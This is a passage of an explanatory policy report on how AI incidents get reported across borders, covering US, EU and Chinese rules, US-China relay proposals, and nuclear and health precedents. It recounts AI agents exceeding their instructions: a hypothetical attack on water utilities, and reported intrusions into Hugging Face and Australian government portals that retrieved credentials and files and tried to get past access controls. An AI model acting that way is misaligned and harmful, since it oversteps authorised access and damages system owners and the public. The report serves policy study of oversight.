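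Federal law has not displaced the state laws. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal regulation overrides some of them. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, still treats a court ruling on these theories as yet to come. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits challenging that law.

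The FRONTIER Act could change this, because it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a version that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep more protective ones. California's 15-day deadline would seem less protective than a federal deadline of 72 hours, while New York's would match it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would still have to decide which law is more protective.

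SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that bought a model for secret work could conceivably use such a contract to keep an incident from the state. California's emergency office may also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of SB 53's own, even if the federal rule sends no report to California.

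### Europe's claim on American companies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already obliges American developers to report to a foreign authority. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

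Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
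- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold, so it covers much smaller events than SB 53 does. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

"Without undue delay" is vague, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns it into deadlines. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Meta declined, but Article 55 still binds companies that have not signed. The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

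- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A company has five times as long to report a death as to report a broken power station, presumably because the drafters were thinking of how fast the harm might spread. Under the Code, it must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

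OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the first report to the AI Office was due by 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the AI Office could have learned of the link from the news before the report was due.

The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The size of the fine gives companies a reason to report, but the office that receives the report can also investigate the company that sent it. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST to avoid this. A company unsure whether an event qualifies may spend its two days consulting lawyers.

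The AI Office must keep trade secrets and sensitive security information confidential. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A country without an AI law is unlikely to have an AI regulator, and so unlikely to have such an arrangement.

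The Act does not state whether the harm must occur inside the EU. Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident contains such a limit, so a cautious developer might also report damage in Africa or Asia to the AI Office. The Office could then know more about the incident than the government of the country where the damage occurred.

### Cloud providers and the NIS2 directive

A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, covers cybersecurity in important sectors. It applies to cloud providers, and also to many of the organisations that an AI incident might damage, such as electricity companies, hospitals and water suppliers. The directive works through national laws, which some member states passed late. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must report to its national authority or computer security incident response team in three steps:

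1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could have effects across borders.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. A final report within a month of that notification.

A company can send the early warning before anyone has found the cause. Under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase the sender's liability. For the largest organisations in the most critical sectors, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

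NIS2 is unusual in requiring the authorities that receive companies' warnings to pass some of them on. If an incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must inform the other affected states without undue delay, while protecting the reporting company's commercial interests. National response teams may, but need not, cooperate and exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU. Companies must also, where appropriate, tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt their service.

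NIS2 leaves a large gap for cloud providers, which may not have to report an attack that an agent launches on someone else from a rented machine, however much they know about it. They must report significant incidents, which are broadly those that disrupt the provider's own service or compromise its systems and cause considerable damage. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2024, an incident qualifies if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. During an attack launched from a rented machine, the service may be working perfectly, as Modal said its own was in July.

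A cloud provider reports in the member state where it has its main EU establishment, even if the damage was in another. The country where the damage occurred would then depend on the first country to pass the report on.

### China's one-hour rule

China has much shorter deadlines. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to organisations that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. The measures sort incidents into four grades, and the duty to report begins at the second lowest, "relatively major". Operators of critical infrastructure must report to the authority for their sector and to the police within one hour. If the incident is in one of the top two grades, the sector authority has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security.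 Most other companies have four hours to tell the regulator's provincial office.

An operator that does not yet know the cause may send the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must also require its security and maintenance suppliers, by contract or similar means, to tell it promptly about incidents they detect. A foreign company could therefore take on a contractual duty to warn a Chinese operator. The operator must submit a full report within 30 days after it finishes dealing with the incident. The measures leave penalties to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, and call for heavier punishment if late, false or concealed reports lead to serious harm. Operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time can expect leniency.

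The measures name only Chinese authorities as recipients and do not require those authorities to inform other countries. They cover harm to networks and data, graded largely by the consequences for China's own security, economy and public. If criminals used a Chinese developer's model to attack an American hospital while the developer's own systems ran normally, the developer probably would not have to report the attack under these measures. Beijing could then first learn of it from an American complaint. A separate Chinese rule requires software companies to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days, but it covers flaws in software rather than harm done with a model.

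Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They still consider incident reporting within both China and the United States underdeveloped, and warn that poor visibility into domestic incidents could cause confusion between the two governments. China's one-hour rule is consistent with their view, because under it Beijing will usually learn quickly that a network is down, but much less reliably that an AI model was responsible.

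### One incident on several clocks

Suppose that in February 2027 a customer of a large US developer asks AI agents to collect data on water pump performance. The agents go beyond their instructions. At noon on a Saturday they get into the control systems of two large water utilities, one in an EU member state and one in a country outside the EU that has no AI law and no rule on reporting cyber incidents. Pumps burn out at both utilities, which notice immediately. At 9:00 on Monday the developer's engineers discover that their model had caused the damage, which comes to a few million dollars. The developer has signed the EU's Code.

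The table gives the deadlines for two versions of the story, one in which nobody is hurt and one in which untreated water has made people seriously ill in both countries and more are in danger. Both assume that the courts would count what the agents did as a loss of control.

| Who reports, and under what | Nobody hurt | People ill, more in danger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU utility, NIS2 | Sunday noon, with more by Tuesday noon | The same | National authority or response team |
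| Developer, EU AI Act and Code | Wednesday 9:00 | The same | AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" |
| Developer, SB 53 | No report | Tuesday 9:00 (15 days if the danger were not imminent) | An appropriate authority (the state emergency office in the 15-day case) |
| Developer, RAISE Act | No report | Tuesday 9:00 and Thursday 9:00 | Police or a public safety agency, then the new state office |
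| Developer, federal AI law | No report | No report | None |
| Cloud provider, NIS2 | Probably no report, if its service was intact | Probably the same | Authority where it has its main EU establishment |
| Either company, Chinese measures | No report, since no Chinese network was involved | The same | None |
| Either company, law of the second country | No report | No report | None |

The EU member state hears first, because its own utility has to warn it by Sunday noon, almost a day before the developer knows anything. But the utility can report only what it can see, which is that someone got into its controls and the pumps are ruined. The developer sends the explanation to the AI Office in Brussels, possibly as late as Wednesday morning. For up to three days, the member state would be in the position Hugging Face was in during July. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to call the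 member state, although it would be strange if the office did not.

The company might not even have to report by Wednesday. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", and a disruption may not count as irreversible if the utility can buy new pumps. A company that wanted more time could classify the event as a cybersecurity breach and report on the following Saturday.

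In the version without injuries, none of the listed laws requires the developer to tell any American authority. The US government, which would have to send any relayed warning, could learn of the incident from Brussels or the news. In the version with injuries, the developer would have to report to California and New York, and California could pass its report to Washington. If the damaged utility were in China, its operator would have to report within an hour, and the sector authority might then have half an hour to alert Beijing. Chinese officials would know of the damage by Saturday afternoon, but no American company would have to explain it to them.

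The second country has no right to hear from anyone. Its utility may tell its government about the pumps. The government could learn the cause from the AI Office if a confidentiality arrangement existed, from a European response team that happened to have a contact there, or from Washington if Washington knew. In each case, a busy official would have to decide to share the information. Until one did, the country would have to guess who had attacked its water supply, and it might well suspect a neighbour.

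None of these regimes requires a company to warn a state because that state is affected. The EU member state is better off because the developer must report to the EU's regulator, but that duty depends on the model being on the EU market, not on whether the member state has been harmed. A country such as Australia, whose AI law is still being planned, is closer to the second country's position.

SB 53 does not stop the developer from calling the second country's government on Monday morning. The statute treats its duties as additional to any others, and its confidentiality rules restrict what Californian officials may release. The call would be voluntary, however. NIS2 assures those who notify under it that the notice alone will not increase their liability, but the company would not have that assurance. It would also need to check whether other laws, such as export controls or secrecy rules,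 limited what it could disclose.

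## Warnings passed through the company's own government

A company that does not know what it may lawfully tell a foreign government can warn its own government and let it pass the warning on. This takes at least four steps. The company tells a technical agency at home, which tells the foreign ministry or whichever office runs the incident channel. That office tells its foreign counterpart, which tells the people who run the threatened systems. Each intermediary can add information the company lacked, but can also shorten, delay or classify the warning.

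### Four handovers

In the invented warning based on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI tells a foreign government on the evening of 20 July 2026 that OpenAI's agents have broken into that government's servers. Suppose the servers belong to a ministry in Beijing and OpenAI sends the warning through CAISI and the US State Department.

OpenAI's lawyers would probably read the warning first and remove whatever sounded like an admission of fault. CAISI knows the company's staff, so it could confirm that the warning was genuine and add what it had seen in its own tests of the model. It might also consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. If the NSA added intelligence from its own sources, the warning would become classified. Officials could not show it to most of OpenAI's engineers, let alone to Beijing,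 until someone had removed that intelligence.

CAISI's position is weak. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models, but notes that it is not a regulator. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials reportedly told the agency to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI may therefore want permission from its superiors before it forwards bad news about a large American company.

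The State Department could add that the United States had ordered no operation against the ministry, which is the assurance Beijing would most want. Diplomats would first have to ask the intelligence agencies and the armed forces whether this was true. They would also have reason to cut the original warning's mention of an unreleased model, because a rival government would like to know that the model exists and what it can do.

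Most of the delay would probably occur at this stage. Asia Society lists nine American institutions involved in frontier AI, from the Treasury to the Department of Energy, and finds that none is clearly responsible for reducing AI risks with China. Several of them might expect to approve the text. Time zones could add to the delay. At six in the evening in San Francisco, it is nine at night in Washington and nine the next morning in Beijing, so the engineers and the ministry's technicians would be at work while many of the officials between them were at home.

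Someone then has to translate the message, and a tired translator could mistranslate OpenAI's "agents" as "secret agents". Someone in Beijing also has to answer the call. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the military telephone link require 48 hours' notice.

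China's foreign ministry does not run the servers, and Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI in China. It would have to involve the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That agency could add urgency and find the right technicians, but it could also pass on an instruction to replace passwords without the explanation. It might refuse to let the ministry send OpenAI the times and addresses it had requested, because these would reveal details of the inside of a Chinese government network.

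Any questions from the technicians have to go back along the same route. If each handover took three hours, the warning would reach the technicians after 12 hours, and one question and OpenAI's answer would take another 24. The original warning ended with a company security officer's telephone number. If both governments left that line in, the technicians could call the officer directly. Diplomats might well remove it, since an unsupervised conversation between an American company and a Chinese ministry would make both governments nervous.

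### Plans for a relay between Washington and Beijing

Karson and Koh wrote the most detailed design for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after the Beijing summit of May 2026. The US State Department would lead, and CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead so that messages reached technical staff at once. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles arms control notifications. A diplomat directs the center, and a senior military officer is the deputy. Karson and Koh suggest that an AI version could take its deputy from CAISI.

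The channel would be voluntary and would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of models by third parties. Officials would also exchange regular messages when nothing was wrong, to keep the channel working. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need a habit of talking.

Karson and Koh would keep attribution (who is responsible) off the line and handle clearly hostile acts by states through other channels. This should prevent many arguments. But after a break-in, the victim often first wants to know whether it was a hostile act. A cautious official might treat "we ordered no operation" as a statement about responsibility and leave it out, even though it could calm the recipient more than any technical detail.

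In this design, companies would pass warnings to CAISI, which they already talk to about testing, and only governments would use the line itself. The design therefore depends on companies passing on those warnings, which no federal law requires them to do.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a more direct role for companies. It would make notification part of a standing dialogue, modelled on the regular meetings at which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Participants would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups for military and non-military matters, where industry representatives would sit with technical officials and cybersecurity representatives.

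Company staff in such a subgroup could help write the definitions and procedures, and could explain after an incident what their model had done. Their help would be useful because engineers know which facts will be available in the first hour and which will take a week. But attending scheduled meetings would not include engineers in emergency calls or require anyone to report an incident.

The brief *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* gives developers a more definite task, but only after governments have exchanged reports. Governments would report incidents to each other within 48 hours, through existing national contact points. The triggers are low: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or more than an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure. Each report would describe the model, the failure and whether anyone had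 contained it. A working group of developers from both countries would then review the reports. The developers would bring expertise to the review, but their engineers would also be examining competitors' failures, so companies might tell their governments less.

In Ruhl's 2024 hotline proposal, companies are involved only at the first step, as a source of information for their own government. Ruhl wanted either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. The agreement could also commit each government to tell the other about major training runs and new military AI systems, but a government can report a company's training run only if it knows about it. When Ruhl wrote, a 2023 executive order required developers to inform the US government of such runs. President Trump revoked the order, and with it this requirement, in January 2025, within eight months of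 the proposal.

Other writers have argued about who should attend the talks at which the two governments would work out such procedures. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, Brookings Institution) recommends frequent, modest exchanges between technical experts from government agencies, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch outside the schedule when something urgent happens. It quotes the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who wants "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise" at the talks. Triolo also wants the talks to set red lines and create a crisis-management mechanism, goals that MacCarthy and Schonander consider too ambitious for now.

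They accept Triolo's point about expertise but would have government specialists provide it. Asia Society, whose view is closer to Triolo's, argues that small teams inside the leading laboratories hold the knowledge of how frontier models behave, and that any agreement will need a way to include those teams as well as CAISI and its Chinese counterparts.

Both sides of this argument cite the failed US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks failed because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society blames a lack of technical institutions on both sides, and notes that the leaders of the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Whichever account is right, government specialists would be enough for comparing test methods, but during an incident they would still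 have to call the company to find out whether the model was running.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A relay also works only if the home government wants to send the warning. The best-known example of a government withholding one is the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine. Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, and Moscow told no other country. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak in their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. Measurements elsewhere and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow and got no confirmation. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident in a few sentences that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

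The plant's managers had at first wrongly told Moscow that the reactor was intact. But a government commission arrived by Saturday evening, and on Sunday afternoon it evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat. The Soviet government therefore knew enough to move its own people more than a day before it told other countries about the accident. Even Poland, a Soviet ally, had to detect the fallout with its own instruments. It did not start giving out iodine, which protects the thyroid gland if taken early enough, until 29 April.

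Like Hugging Face in July 2026, Sweden and Poland could detect the harm but not its source. Even just a message on the first day giving the place, time and rough size of the release would have saved Sweden from searching its own reactor and let Poland start giving out iodine sooner.

Governments wrote this lesson into the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted in September 1986 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. If an accident may send a dangerous release across a border, the state responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The first message gives the nature, time and location of the accident. The state must then supply and update the information others need to protect people, including the presumed cause, the make-up of the release, the weather and its own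 measurements. Each member names a contact point available around the clock.

The convention also requires a state to warn others about accidents at facilities belonging to companies under its "jurisdiction or control", so a government cannot excuse its silence by pointing out that the plant was private. A similar AI convention would make the United States responsible for warning other states about an OpenAI accident, which would give the US government a strong reason to make OpenAI report it promptly.

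Deciding which state owed the warning would be harder for an AI model than for a reactor, which stands in one country. An American company's model may run on machines in Ireland for a customer in Brazil. All three governments would have some jurisdiction over what happened, and each might wait for the others to act. A treaty could avoid this by placing the duty on the developer's home government unless another state had already sent the warning.

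The convention also cannot force a government to report an accident. The state where the accident occurs decides whether the release could matter to other countries, and it faces no penalty for keeping quiet. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source, and no state has notified the others of an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have applied. A government trying to hide a more serious release could start with the same denial.

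### A shared body that can ask questions

In public health, the World Health Organization (WHO) can partly make up for a government's silence by asking it about unofficial reports. In February 2003 the WHO heard through an email and internet reports about a dangerous new pneumonia, later called SARS, in southern China, where the first cases had occurred the previous November. It asked the Chinese government, which the next day confirmed 305 cases and five deaths.

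The revised International Health Regulations of 2005 turned this practice into a procedure. States must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may become an international emergency. The WHO may also use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists or laboratories. Before acting on such a report, it must consult the state concerned and try to verify the report. The state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the state then declines the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

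WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found online reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. They asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials supplied some on 3 January. China answered within days, whereas SARS had gone unreported for months, but the Chinese government still controlled what information it shared. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

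A similar body for AI could use evidence that one limited to relaying messages would ignore. Transluce found attempted attacks on Canada's national library and archives but could not confidently say whose agents were responsible. A shared body could have asked the US government to check, the US government could have asked OpenAI, and Canada might have had an answer within days. The company's logs would still have passed through its home government, but the evidence of harm would have prompted the request, so nobody at the company would have had to recognise the incident first.

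No AI body has these powers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, shares research and testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China was not among its initial members. A new body would also have to handle a kind of secret that the WHO seldom does, because others may learn from the details of an AI incident how to cause one.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

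In the second half of 2026 the United States ran a real relay, although the subject was a discovery and not an accident. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. No model was attacking anyone, and the weaknesses had always been there. The information passed in these stages:

- Summer: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration asked the companies to pause this work.
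- October: some of the laboratories had suspended the work by this month at the NSA's request, as Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Une sorte de régime réglementaire secret »*, reports.
- 2 December: the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use (PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)).
- 3 December: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery and revealed that its US partner had told it through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, gives no date for that briefing.
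- 5 December: the two companies published a joint statement, and the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued one alongside it.

Britain is the only foreign state publicly reported to have received a briefing. Washington may have told other close partners in private. The European Union seems not to have been briefed. According to a Politico report summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo on 4 December, European officials were trying to assess the risk and reassure the public with little reliable information. EU governments were exchanging information and the European Commission was holding internal consultations. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to get the most important facts late. No public report mentions a briefing for Beijing, and VandeHei writes that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

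Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had then consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were. But if the companies first spoke to the government before the end of summer, at least ten weeks passed between that first contact and the public warning.

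How the companies shared the news may have contributed to this. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The talks that began in the summer look like information sharing, which suits a discovery whose importance becomes clear gradually but provides no obvious moment at which officials must decide whether to tell another state.

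### Should the relay be the only route?

There are good reasons for governments to send these warnings themselves. Only a government can say that it ordered no attack, or promise that its police will investigate. An official in another capital cannot easily tell whether a call from a stranger at a technology company is a hoax, whereas a State Department message sent through an agreed channel is easy to recognise as genuine. But an official message can still be inaccurate. Asia Society emphasises that in both Washington and Beijing, the specialists often work outside the offices that have authority. The affected state may therefore receive a genuine warning from someone who lacks the expertise to answer questions about it.

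The encryption case is good evidence for secrecy. A full technical account might have helped attackers more than defenders, and according to VandeHei the secret held for months. Most recipients did not need the details because the remedy was already public, and the NSA could urge everyone to move to newer encryption standards without naming the algorithms at risk. In an accident, however, the remedy often depends on the details. The technicians in Beijing would need the list of stolen passwords that night, and general advice to improve their security would help them little.

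Secrecy also left other governments unsure how worried to be. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. After its classified briefing, Britain's NCSC kept its existing target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but insisted it was not optional. The difference in dates may have a simple explanation, such as the age of government computers, but a government without a briefing cannot tell whether the companies are too cautious or Britain is not cautious enough.

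Sending warnings through a single government did not prevent contradictory messages in December. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, and the NSA did not make clear whether its warning was about that attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

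Supporters of the relay can plausibly reply that separate statements from several companies and governments would have caused more confusion, and that the coordinated statements of 5 December were an improvement. But one of the most useful clarifications came earlier, from London, where a second source cleared up confusion left by the first without revealing the secret. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper. When reporters asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA.

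It is easier to limit filtering than to prevent it. A rule could require each office to forward the company's technical text unchanged and attach its own comments separately. An office that had to remove something could mark the gap so that the recipient knew to ask about it. Karson and Koh recommend a standard template based on existing frameworks for AI incidents, which would help because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Governments would resist marking every cut, since a rival would learn something even from a gap beside the word "model".

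The government may not be to blame for the apparent delay of ten weeks or more in the encryption case. VandeHei reports that the NSA's public warning came sooner than the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it. Officials also had a reason to wait, because the warning would alert attackers as well as defenders. Waiting usually has less benefit after an accident, so governments could save time in those cases by deciding in advance which kinds of warning an official on duty may forward without asking anyone. China's rules already require some authorities to pass reports of major network incidents up to national agencies within half an hour. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a comparable time limit for passing a company's AI warning to another country.

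Distrust of the sender is harder to fix. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their security. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. In 2014, US standards officials withdrew an algorithm for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it. Allies have some reason to wonder whether the agency tells them everything it learns from the companies. Beijing has more reason to wonder, and Asia Society observes that close work between American laboratories and the government already contributes to a Chinese belief that the laboratories are part of the national security state.

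The usual answer is to send warnings through civilian agencies, as Karson and Koh propose. Yet VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. Even if that overlooks CAISI, a warning about encryption will probably pass through the NSA, even when the official channel is civilian. Foreign recipients are least inclined to believe the NSA, although it is the agency best able to check the warning.

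A warning is more convincing if the recipient can check it. Whitehouse could tell the British public that the discovery was "valid", which probably carried more weight with them than the NSA's word. Britain could check the claim because it has its own specialists and a close intelligence relationship with Washington. A country with neither would have to take the American account on trust, or get its evidence from the company or a shared body.

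None of these repairs works if the home government decides to send nothing. It might fear embarrassment, as Moscow did in 1986, want to protect an important company, or consider the affected state too unimportant to warn. A rule that allowed only relayed warnings would then keep the facts from the affected state even if the company's engineers were ready to share them.

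## A direct warning to a foreign government: OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal

In September 2026 OpenAI emailed an Australian agency directly to warn it that one of the company's models had got into a government server nearly twelve weeks earlier. The agency took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

Outsiders can follow this case unusually closely. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to the Australian parliament, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the main messages in a timeline.

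### What the agent did

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes figures on the scheme's use and cost on a public website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the site's contents as non-sensitive statistics, including spending data.

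Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and had trouble finding the figures. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

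OpenAI later admitted that the model had run commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog's digest of press reports and company statements. OpenAI said that the model had not accessed anyone's individual records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" the government did not believe anyone's personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

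OpenAI's agents had also accessed other Australian government sites. They obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and configuration data and survey statistics from a Victorian health department reporting system. By 6 October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth.

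### Where the time went

The table divides the delay by the five stages of a warning, using Canberra dates.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Deciding to tell | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Sending | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | None, but the email went to a public inbox |
| Receiving and checking | 10 to 19 September | 36 hours to notice the email, five days to confirm the flaw, nine days to reach senior offices |
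| Acting | Repairs under way by 14 September, public announcement on 24 September | Four days to the repairs, 14 to the announcement |

Press reports usually put the delay between the access and the email at 84 days, as in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That count runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

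The news took 92 days to get from the server to the prime minister's office, and for 83 of those days it had not left OpenAI. The public inbox accounted for only a day and a half of the delay, though it became the best-known detail of the affair and Albanese complained about it.

### Why OpenAI waited

The Hugging Face break-in in July prompted OpenAI to search its records of billions of earlier training and testing runs, and the search revealed the access. The security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, and the company could have emailed Services Australia that week.

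OpenAI chose to investigate before notifying the government. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account. This reasoning has some merit, because an early warning may be wrong, and a government that receives several wrong ones may stop reading them carefully.

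But the extra four weeks did not produce a full account. In its five-paragraph email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the model had reached the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. It added that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A technician who relied on the email would have had less reason to change the passwords. A two-line message in mid-August that left the question of credentials open would have been both earlier and more accurate.

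The wait also left the server exposed. The agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, so for at least 29 days OpenAI had known of a way into a government server without the server's owner knowing about it. The OpenAI agent may have done nothing more there after June, but anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

OpenAI sent news of the break-in to an email address for tips from the public, although it had access to senior members of the Australian government. The Guardian reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the incident. The company already knew about it by then, though it is unclear whether Altman did. If the meeting took place after 10 September, Altman could have assumed that the government had read OpenAI's email.

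OpenAI also decided for itself which cases were worth reporting. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September and the New South Wales bureau on 18 September. It did not tell the Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, the day the Medicare case became public. OpenAI said the institute's case fell below the company's threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". It acknowledged that its agents had separately tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. Many security teams would want to know about a failed attempt, since the next one might succeed.

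### What happened to the email

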